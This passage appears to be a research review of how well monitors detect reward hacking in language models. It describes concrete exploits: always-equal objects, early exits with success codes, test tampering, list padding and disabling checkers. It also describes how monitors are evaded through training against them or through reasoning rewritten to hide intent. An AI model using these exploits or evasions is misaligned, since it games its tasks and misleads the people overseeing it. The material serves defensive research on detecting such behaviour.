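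This is a realistic concern for developers who start from a released model, since many released models already cheat on some tasks. Wang and colleagues acknowledge the weakness and suggest setting the threshold on a small, checked set of examples, or using a percentile instead of the average. They did not test either remedy. They also focused on loopholes that models learned to exploit during training, and did not fully examine models that recognise a leaked answer without that training.

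Wang and colleagues expect that if a developer penalised high scores during training, the model would learn exploits that score low because they work only after the full reasoning. They left this for later work.

### Written reasoning as evidence

Reading a model's reasoning remains useful when the model states its plan. In *Terminal Wrench*, GPT-5.4 caught nearly twice as many exploits when it could read the agent's reasoning. A reader can also recognise a plan to fool the grader without having a description of the exploit.

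Such plans don't always appear in a model's reasoning. The reasoning monitor had an F1 below 0.1 on code because the reasoning looked like a normal justification of the program. A larger monitor helped in the maths experiments, but going from 14 to 72 billion parameters improved detection little. Exploits by stronger models were harder to detect because those models' reasoning was more convincing.

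A model's written reasoning may also describe a decision it has already made. In *Therefore I am. I Think*, Esakkiraja, Akhiyarov and colleagues (2026) trained a probe to predict whether a model would call a tool, and the probe sometimes succeeded before the model had written any reasoning. They then altered the model's internal activity to push it towards the other choice, which changed its behaviour in 7% to 79% of cases, depending on the model and benchmark. The model often justified the new choice in its reasoning instead of resisting it. The study covered ordinary decisions about tools, but a model could also decide to use an exploit before writing its justification.

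Penalising a model's suspicious reasoning during training can make that reasoning less reliable as evidence of cheating. Baker and colleagues at OpenAI found in 2025 that a model may learn to hide its intention while continuing to cheat.

### Grouping responses by their gradients

A model's internal activity could reveal an exploit that does not show in its text. Wang, Pham and colleagues use a *gradient*, which describes how the model's weights would have to change to make a given response more likely. Two responses with similar wording may have different gradients if the model processes them differently.

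For each response, the method calculates gradients for small add-on networks in five of the model's layers and compresses them into a short list of numbers, called a fingerprint. A clustering program sorts the fingerprints into two groups. A reviewer then reads the 16 responses nearest the centre of each group and decides which group contains the exploits. In the experiments, the reviewer was a strong language model that looked for suspicious patterns without a description of the loophole.

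The F1 was around 80% on coding and on logic puzzles, where the models could earn rewards by guessing among a few options. On the puzzles, a judge labelled a response as an exploit if its reasoning didn't support the correct answer. The method became less accurate on maths once over 90% of responses were exploits, because the clustering program tends to form groups of similar size. It could also be less accurate when an exploit is very rare, because the responses that use it may be too few to form one of the two groups.

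The researchers also used the fingerprints to choose examples for further training. They started with maths and coding models that had partly learned to exploit leaked answers, collected responses with correct final answers, and trained the models on a selection of them. The table shows the share of problems that the retrained models then solved without relying on the leak.

| Selection of training responses | Maths | Coding |
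|---|---|---|
| None (starting model) | 30.5% | 19.6% |
| Random | 32.0% | 15.9% |
| Truncated-reasoning test | 35.0% | 15.4% |
| Gradient fingerprints | 37.1% | 23.3% |
| Model trained without any leaks | 48.4% | 36.5% |

In maths, both detectors removed enough exploits to help. In coding, only the fingerprints led to a better model than the starting one, and neither method came close to the results of training on clean data.

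The fingerprints can reveal an exploit only if a person or model reading the sampled responses recognises that something is wrong. This is harder for the exploits of most concern here, because their text looks plausible. The reader still has an advantage over a monitor that judges each response separately, because the reader needs only enough clues to label a whole group.

### Structure without behavioural labels

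Ustaomeroglu and Qu follow the model's internal activity as it writes. Their method, *representational effective theory*, compresses this activity into a *macrostate*, a list of 128 numbers that summarises what the model has been computing so far. The idea comes from physics, where temperature and pressure describe a gas without tracking each molecule.

If h₁, …, hₜ are the activity at each token up to the present one, an encoder network f calculates the macrostate

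zₜ = f(h₁, …, hₜ).

A second network uses zₜ to predict the next macrostate, and training adjusts both networks to make the prediction accurate. This tends to keep information about the computation's future steps in the macrostate and discard other details. The basic version uses no labels for good or bad behaviour. A supervised version also trains some of the 128 numbers to indicate reward hacking.

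The experiments used GPT-OSS 20B and a version of it that had learned to cheat on coding problems. The test software had three known flaws. A program could return an object that counts as equal to anything, end the test process early with a success code, or change the test report. The researchers trained the encoders on the original model's activity as it read synthetic examples, then applied them to responses from the cheating version.

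They sorted the macrostates into 64 clusters and merged these into 12 groups. Another language model named the clusters and groups from excerpts, without being told which excerpts contained exploits. For one problem, the coding model had to write a number as a sum of six numbers containing only the digits 0, 4 and 7. The unlabelled version placed the response's mathematical reasoning, its thoughts about the evaluator and its code for the always-equal object in different groups.

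To measure this separation, the researchers picked out the groups in which most labelled tokens belonged to exploits. The table shows how well these groups captured exploits in 553 new responses.

| Labels used to train the encoder | Share of tokens in these groups that belong to exploits | Share of all exploit tokens that fall in these groups |
|---|---|---|
| None | 72.0% | 93.3% |
| Exploit or honest | 81.1% | 98.5% |
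| Exploit or honest, and type of exploit | 87.1% | 96.9% |

Exploits made up only about 8% of the labelled tokens overall, so even the version without labels had concentrated them strongly. Labels made the groups purer and changed how they divided the behaviour. Without labels, one group contained reasoning about the always-equal object, reasoning about the early exit, and legitimate checks of the output format. The two exploits had separate groups when the labels specified the type of exploit.

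Some exploit code was hard to distinguish from honest work in the unlabelled version. A group for writing final answers included code from one response that ended the test process and code from another that ignored its input and returned a fixed answer. A developer who looked only at the group names could have missed both.

The unlabelled version also had help from known exploits and from labels. About half of the synthetic examples showed one of the three exploits, so the encoder had processed such text even though nobody had marked it. Ustaomeroglu and Qu fitted the clusters to responses from the cheating model, in which exploits were already common, and then needed labels to choose the suspicious groups. They did not test this version as a monitor. It might help a person explore what a model is doing, but whether it could flag an unfamiliar exploit is unknown.

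On average, macrostates moved closer to the exploit clusters before the first passage that a judge labelled as hacking. This movement could provide an early warning. However, the judge labelled only passages in which the model committed to an exploit, so the model may already have discussed one earlier.

### What the replay tests measured

The supervised monitor, trained on labelled examples of the same three exploits, flagged all 278 cheating test responses and 14 of the 275 honest ones. Ustaomeroglu and Qu then checked whether it still worked after they had used it to guide training. They ran the same 553 responses through the newly trained models and applied the monitor to the resulting activity.

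The outcome depended on how the monitor had been used in training. In one method, flagged text lowered the reward, and the monitor still caught nearly all the cheating responses afterwards. In the other, training adjusted the model's weights directly to reduce the monitor's score. After 720 steps, the monitor flagged nothing at its original threshold, and cheating had returned in all three runs. The monitor's scores still ranked exploit tokens above honest ones, with an AUROC of about 0.99, so a new threshold might have made it work again. A developer would need known exploits to discover that the old threshold had stopped working.

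The newly trained models only read these responses, so the replay tested whether the monitor could still recognise the three familiar exploits in supplied text. A model that had found a fourth exploit could have passed.

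## How trained monitors fare on exploits left out of their training

A monitor trained on known exploits helps against unseen ones only if what it has learned carries over to them. Researchers test this by leaving something out of the training data and checking whether the monitor can recognise it. For example, they might train the monitor only on rollouts in which one model special-cases the tests of programming problems. The difficulty of the test depends on what they leave out.

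| Left out of training | Example of a test rollout | What stays familiar |
|---|---|---|
| The prompt | The same model special-cases the tests of a new problem | The exploit, the data format and the model |
| The data source | A rollout from another research group's dataset | Possibly the exploit |
| The type of exploit | The same model deletes a failing test | The data format and the model |
| The policy | A different model, or the same one after more training, special-cases the tests | The exploit and the data format |

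Leaving a type of exploit out of training is the closest approximation to testing a monitor on an unseen exploit. The approximation is better if the source and the policy are also new, because a developer would probably encounter a new exploit in a new environment. Even then, the exploit is missing only from the monitor's training examples, and the researchers who left it out already knew about it.

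Splitting a dataset at random leaves very little out of the monitor's training. *RH-Detect* warns that the monitor can then rely on recurring templates, formatting and labelling habits. Some datasets also pair an exploit with an honest answer to the same prompt, so a random split can put that prompt in both the training and test sets.

### Leaving out a data source

*RH-Detect* combines 92,761 rows from parts of eleven public datasets. Its main experiments used 5,021 rollouts from six of those datasets. The researchers first had six existing language models, without further training, rate how likely each rollout was to contain reward hacking. The best, Qwen 3.5 Flash, had an AUROC of 0.962 on the pooled rollouts.

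A pooled AUROC can hide failures. Suppose dataset A has nine exploits and one honest rollout, while dataset B has one exploit and nine honest rollouts. A detector that can tell only which dataset a rollout came from gives everything in A a score of 0.9 and everything in B a score of 0.1. Its AUROC within each dataset is 0.5, no better than guessing. Its AUROC on the pooled data is 0.90, because 81 of the 100 pairs of exploit and honest rollouts compare an exploit from A with an honest rollout from B.

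The six sources each have roughly as many exploits as honest rollouts, so this effect should be small. The sources' sizes matter more, because two datasets without multi-step tool use supply 73% of the rollouts and largely determine the pooled score. The two with multi-step tool use, MALT (a collection of agent runs from METR) and the TRACE benchmark of coding rollouts, supply only 19%. The table compares accuracy on these two with accuracy on the other four, for the five models that judged all six sources.

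| Monitor | Other four sources | Multi-step tool use | Difference (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3.5 Flash | 96.1% | 80.2% | −15.9 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite | 95.9% | 82.5% | −13.4 |
| Llama 4 Scout | 88.3% | 76.2% | −12.1 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 91.9% | 81.2% | −10.7 |
| GPT-5 Nano | 73.6% | 83.0% | +9.4 |

For the four stronger monitors, the share of exploits caught fell by about 25 to 28 percentage points. The tool-use rollouts are also longer and differ in their exploits and labelling, so the cause of the drop is unclear from this comparison.

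The researchers then fine-tuned a small model, Qwen3.5-4B, on five sources at a time and tested it on the sixth.

| Source left out | AUROC before training | AUROC after training |
|---|---|---|
| Jozdien's realistic reward hacks | 0.745 | 0.984 |
| MALT | 0.881 | 0.937 |
| Countdown-Code | 0.969 | 0.999 |
| TRACE benchmark | 0.716 | 0.742 |
| Matonski's prompts | 0.977 | 0.982 |
| School of Reward Hacks | 0.869 | 0.729 |
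| Average | 0.859 | 0.895 |

Training helped on five of the six sources, but sharing a type of exploit did not guarantee a gain. Jozdien's dataset had the largest gain and School of Reward Hacks had the only loss, though both contain the same two broad categories of exploit, gaming the style of an answer and gaming its evaluation.

Of the sources in the experiment, Countdown-Code comes closest to an unseen type of exploit. In all its exploits, the agent disables the program that checks its answers, and no other source has exploits of this type. The trained monitor distinguished these exploits from non-exploits almost perfectly. However, the untrained model was already close to perfect, and the training data included agents that had altered tests in other ways.

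Fine-tuning also made monitors more confident in some of their mistakes. The average logarithmic loss, which heavily penalises confident errors, rose from 0.55 to 1.37. The training also failed to carry over to a different format. Monitors trained on free-form answers reached an AUROC of 0.997 on new free-form answers but 0.445, no better than chance, on multiple-choice questions about reward hacking.

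### Leaving out a type of exploit

*hacktrace* provides a more direct test, with 173,561 rollouts of the model Qwen3-8B on programming-contest problems. The model could edit the visible tests in one version of the task and only read them in the other. The prompts permitted shortcuts. Without that permission, the model took shortcuts in 19.5% of rollouts when it could edit the tests and in 0.9% when it could only read them.

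The main monitor scores each token using the model's internal activity at two layers, then averages the eight highest scores. The researchers retrained it without one type of exploit, then tested it on that type in new problems. They computed AUROC by comparing only rollouts on the same problem, so a monitor cannot score well merely by recognising problems where cheating is more likely.

| Type of exploit | Trained on all types | Trained without this type |
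|---|---|---|
| Hard-coded outputs | 0.996 | 0.992 |
| Special-casing of visible inputs | 1.000 | 0.999 |
| Tampering with tests | 0.968 | 0.764 |

Hard-coding and special-casing both put expected answers into the program, so a monitor that has learned to detect one has nearly learned to detect the other. A coarser taxonomy would count them as a single type. Test tampering happens in a different file and looks quite different, so 0.764 is the more relevant figure for an exploit unlike any in the training data.

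Small design choices also had large effects. When the researchers trained only on the version with editable tests, where most exploits were tampering, the main monitor scored 0.959 on the read-only version, while a variant that learned how much weight to give each token scored 0.671. In a different coding environment, the variant scored 0.917 and the main monitor 0.634. The main monitor had done better in cross-validation on the training problems, so a developer with only familiar exploits to test on would have chosen the worse monitor for the new environment.

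In *Adversarial Reward Auditing for Active Detection and Mitigation of Reward Hacking* (2026), a detector trained on flattering agreement and tested on answers padded for length, or the reverse, reached an AUROC of 0.75 to 0.77. A detector trained on either of these exploits and tested on the gaming of coding tasks, or the reverse, reached only 0.55 to 0.62.

### An exploit that the instructions don't name

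Many monitors are language models that follow written instructions and haven't learned from labelled rollouts. The equivalent test for these monitors uses an exploit that the instructions don't mention. Kezendirane (2026), in *Hacking or Just Failing?*, ran such a test with an agent that matches customer orders to delivery records. The agent's score is the share of orders on its list that it has marked complete. The monitor's instructions named two exploits, removing unfinished orders from the list and marking orders complete without evidence.

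The unnamed exploit was padding the list of orders. An agent that has finished two of four required orders scores 50%. If it then adds and completes two orders from another batch, its score rises to 4/6, or 67%, although it has made no progress on the required orders. The agent handles the extra orders correctly, so no single step looks wrong.

Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite caught all ten scripted examples of the named exploits but none of five examples of padding. It also missed all 25 examples of padding in a second test. One set of instructions defined manipulation as any action that raises the visible score without corresponding progress, but this made no difference. Gemini usually described the extra orders accurately but then classified the rollout as an incomplete task.

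A weaker monitor, Llama 3.1 8B, flagged all 25 examples and none of 25 similar honest rollouts. But its explanations described actions the agent had not taken, and when Kezendirane gave it additional structured evidence, it also flagged 15 of the honest rollouts, so its perfect score is poor evidence that it recognised padding. A benchmark that counts only correct flags would rank it far above Gemini, which at least identified what the agent had done.

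### Attempts that fail

A policy may try a new exploit several times before it works, so failed attempts can give a developer an early warning. To test whether monitors learn to recognise these attempts, *hacktrace* labels each rollout in two ways. The attempt label is positive if the final program or tests contain a shortcut. The success label also requires the program to pass the visible tests and fail a hidden set.

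When the agent could edit the tests, the training data contained 11,003 attempts, of which only 294 succeeded. Labels based on success therefore marked 97% of attempts as honest. Monitors of internal activity trained on these labels detected attempts with an AUROC of 0.13 to 0.65, compared with 0.96 to 0.998 for monitors trained on attempt labels. An AUROC below 0.5 means the monitor usually scored attempts as less suspicious than honest work.

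The difference was smaller when the tests were read-only, because most attempts succeeded in that setting. On failed attempts, monitors trained on attempt labels scored 0.05 to 0.15 higher.

### When the policy changes

The researchers also used the monitor's score as a penalty in reinforcement learning, which changes the policy being monitored. A rollout's reward was R − λψ, where R is 1 if the program passes the visible tests and 0 otherwise, ψ is the monitor's score from 0 to 1, and λ is the penalty's weight.

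A weak penalty can fail to prevent cheating even if the monitor detects it. With a penalty weight of λ = 0.5, successful exploits had an average monitor score of 0.88, so they still earned 1 − 0.44 = 0.56. Honest programs that failed the tests received about −0.08. Some training problems had tests that no honest program could pass, so cheating still earned the most reward on those problems. After training, about 81% of passing solutions on held-out problems were still exploits. With weights of 2 or 10, that share was 1–5%, compared with 82–91% without a penalty.

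The main monitor kept working during this training. Its AUROC on the policy's own passing solutions was 0.95 late in the first 120 steps, 0.89 over the next 120 and 0.98 over the 120 after that. A simpler monitor, which counted words and phrases in the final files, did much worse when used as a penalty. Its AUROC fell from 0.96 to 0.14 by step 240, as the policy wrote shortcuts with few of the comments that had made them detectable. Cheating returned to 46% of passing solutions in training. The main monitor, which was not used to train the policy in that run, flagged 96% of the shortcuts.

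These runs tested the monitor on a new policy but not on new exploits. The agent could not edit the tests, so it could cheat only by hard-coding or special-casing, and the monitor had learned to detect both. The training method also matters. In replay tests by Ustaomeroglu and Qu, training directly against the monitor stopped the alarms for all four kinds of monitor.

Monitors learn mostly from examples of exploits that someone asked a model to produce. Kezendirane cites work by Li and colleagues (2026) in which monitors trained on such examples often failed to recognise exploits that arose during reinforcement learning.

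### Exploits that look like honest work

For *Terminal Wrench*, researchers told three leading models to look for ways to pass command-line tasks without solving them as intended. The models made over 40,000 attempts at 1,860 tasks from five public benchmarks, and the researchers confirmed that 331 of the tasks, about 18%, were exploitable. Most of the exploits were specific to a task, so a list of general tricks would not have been enough to find them.

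GPT-5.4 was a weaker monitor without the agent's reasoning, but that comparison overstates how much the reasoning helps, because the rollouts with full reasoning still contained the instruction to cheat (Belenky, Itria and Johns, 2026, *Cheap Reward Hacking Detection*). A word count of the first two actions detects these rollouts with an AUROC of about 0.97.

*Terminal Wrench* also includes a version without the instruction, in which a model rewrote the reasoning to remove mentions of cheating.

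| What GPT-5.4 could read | AUROC | Exploits caught when flagging 5% of honest rollouts |
|---|---|---|
| Instruction to cheat, full reasoning and actions | 0.97 | 82% |
| Rewritten reasoning and actions | 0.95 | 62% |
| Actions and results only | 0.92 | 44% |

Belenky and colleagues flagged 34.3% of rollouts even in the rewritten version because the agent still seemed to refer to its assignment. They also found that such references greatly raised GPT-5.4's suspicion scores. The median score was 0.94 for rollouts in which a model had been told to cheat but had earned no reward by cheating, compared with 0.05 for ordinary honest rollouts. About half of the rollouts in the first group were legitimate solutions, and some were failures.

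Actions alone gave a small monitor much less information. When Belenky and colleagues trained one from scratch without the agent's reasoning, it had an AUROC of 0.76 and caught 23% of exploits while flagging 5% of honest rollouts. The exploits it caught often included commands that searched for the checker or its secrets. The ones it missed consisted mostly of listing, opening and searching files, which honest programmers also do.

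Two types of exploit became harder to detect than the others when the reasoning no longer mentioned cheating. In *algorithmic simplification*, the agent uses a trivial method that happens to pass. In a *constraint loophole*, it follows the task's literal wording but not its intent. Neither requires a forbidden action, so a monitor has to understand the task's purpose to detect them.

On the TRACE benchmark, described in *Benchmarking Reward Hack Detection in Code Environments via Contrastive Analysis*, language models were good at identifying exploits that altered tests or targeted particular test cases. They did much worse on leaked information, misuse of tools and manipulation of style. The best monitor, GPT-5.2, had an F1 of 45% when it judged rollouts one at a time and 63% when it could compare several. Monitors often misclassified worthless programs as ordinary bad engineering. They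 also tended to accept an exploit if the user had accepted it.

### Hidden tests as a second check

Hidden tests need no description of an exploit. *EvilGenie* evaluated them on 154 hard programming problems, with OpenAI's Codex, Anthropic's Claude Code and Google's Gemini CLI as the agents. It withheld 30% of each problem's test cases, up to ten, and left the rest where the agent could read or edit them.

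Fourteen programs passed the visible tests but failed a hidden one.

| What a human reviewer found | Programs |
|---|---|
| Reward hacking, such as hard-coded answers | 7 |
| Heuristic that does not solve the general problem | 3 |
| Correct method that was too slow | 3 |
| Honest program that missed an unusual case | 1 |

The hidden tests also missed several problems. Three of Claude Code's heuristic programs passed every test because the test cases covered too little of the problem. One heuristic program solved small inputs by brute force and printed 0 for all large ones, on the assumption that 0 was usually right. Gemini once edited the testing script, which counted as reward hacking, but its program was correct and passed. Some of Claude Code's attempts at hard-coding failed even the visible tests, so a check limited to passing programs would have missed them.

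GPT-5 did better by reading the problem and the final program. On the 145 or so problems with sound tests, it raised one false alarm and missed no known case of reward hacking. It made more mistakes on the few problems whose tests rejected valid answers or contradicted the task, where it is also less clear what counts as an exploit. Contest programs are short and have precise specifications, so these results may not carry over to larger projects.

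### Exploits missing from the answer key

The reviewers for *EvilGenie* examined 27 cases that a detector had flagged or that GPT-5 had labeled heuristic. They spot-checked some of the others and assumed that the rest contained no reward hacking. An exploit that every detector missed would therefore probably count as honest work, and missing it would not lower GPT-5's score.

The same problem affects every benchmark in this section, because they count only exploits that a person, program or model recognised. The TRACE benchmark's exploits came from a written list of 54 types, and *hacktrace* used a language model to sort rollouts into eight categories. Suppose a set of rollouts contains 100 exploits and the labels identify 80. A monitor that catches 76 of those 80 but only 4 of the other 20 has a measured detection rate of 95% and a true rate of 80%.

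The first labelling of *hacktrace* skipped many rollouts that had failed the visible tests or contained very short programs. An audit found exploits among them, including cases where the agent had emptied the test files. Judging the skipped rollouts added 8,413 exploits, about a quarter of the final total. Two monitors trained on the earlier labels had learned to rank emptied test files as less suspicious than honest failures, with AUROCs of 0.16 and 0.20.

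The researchers could correct these labels because their judge recognised the exploits once it looked at them. If a judge examines an exploit and still mistakes it for honest work, looking at more rollouts won't correct the label. A high score on such a benchmark is therefore only indirect evidence that a monitor would catch an exploit that nobody has recognised.
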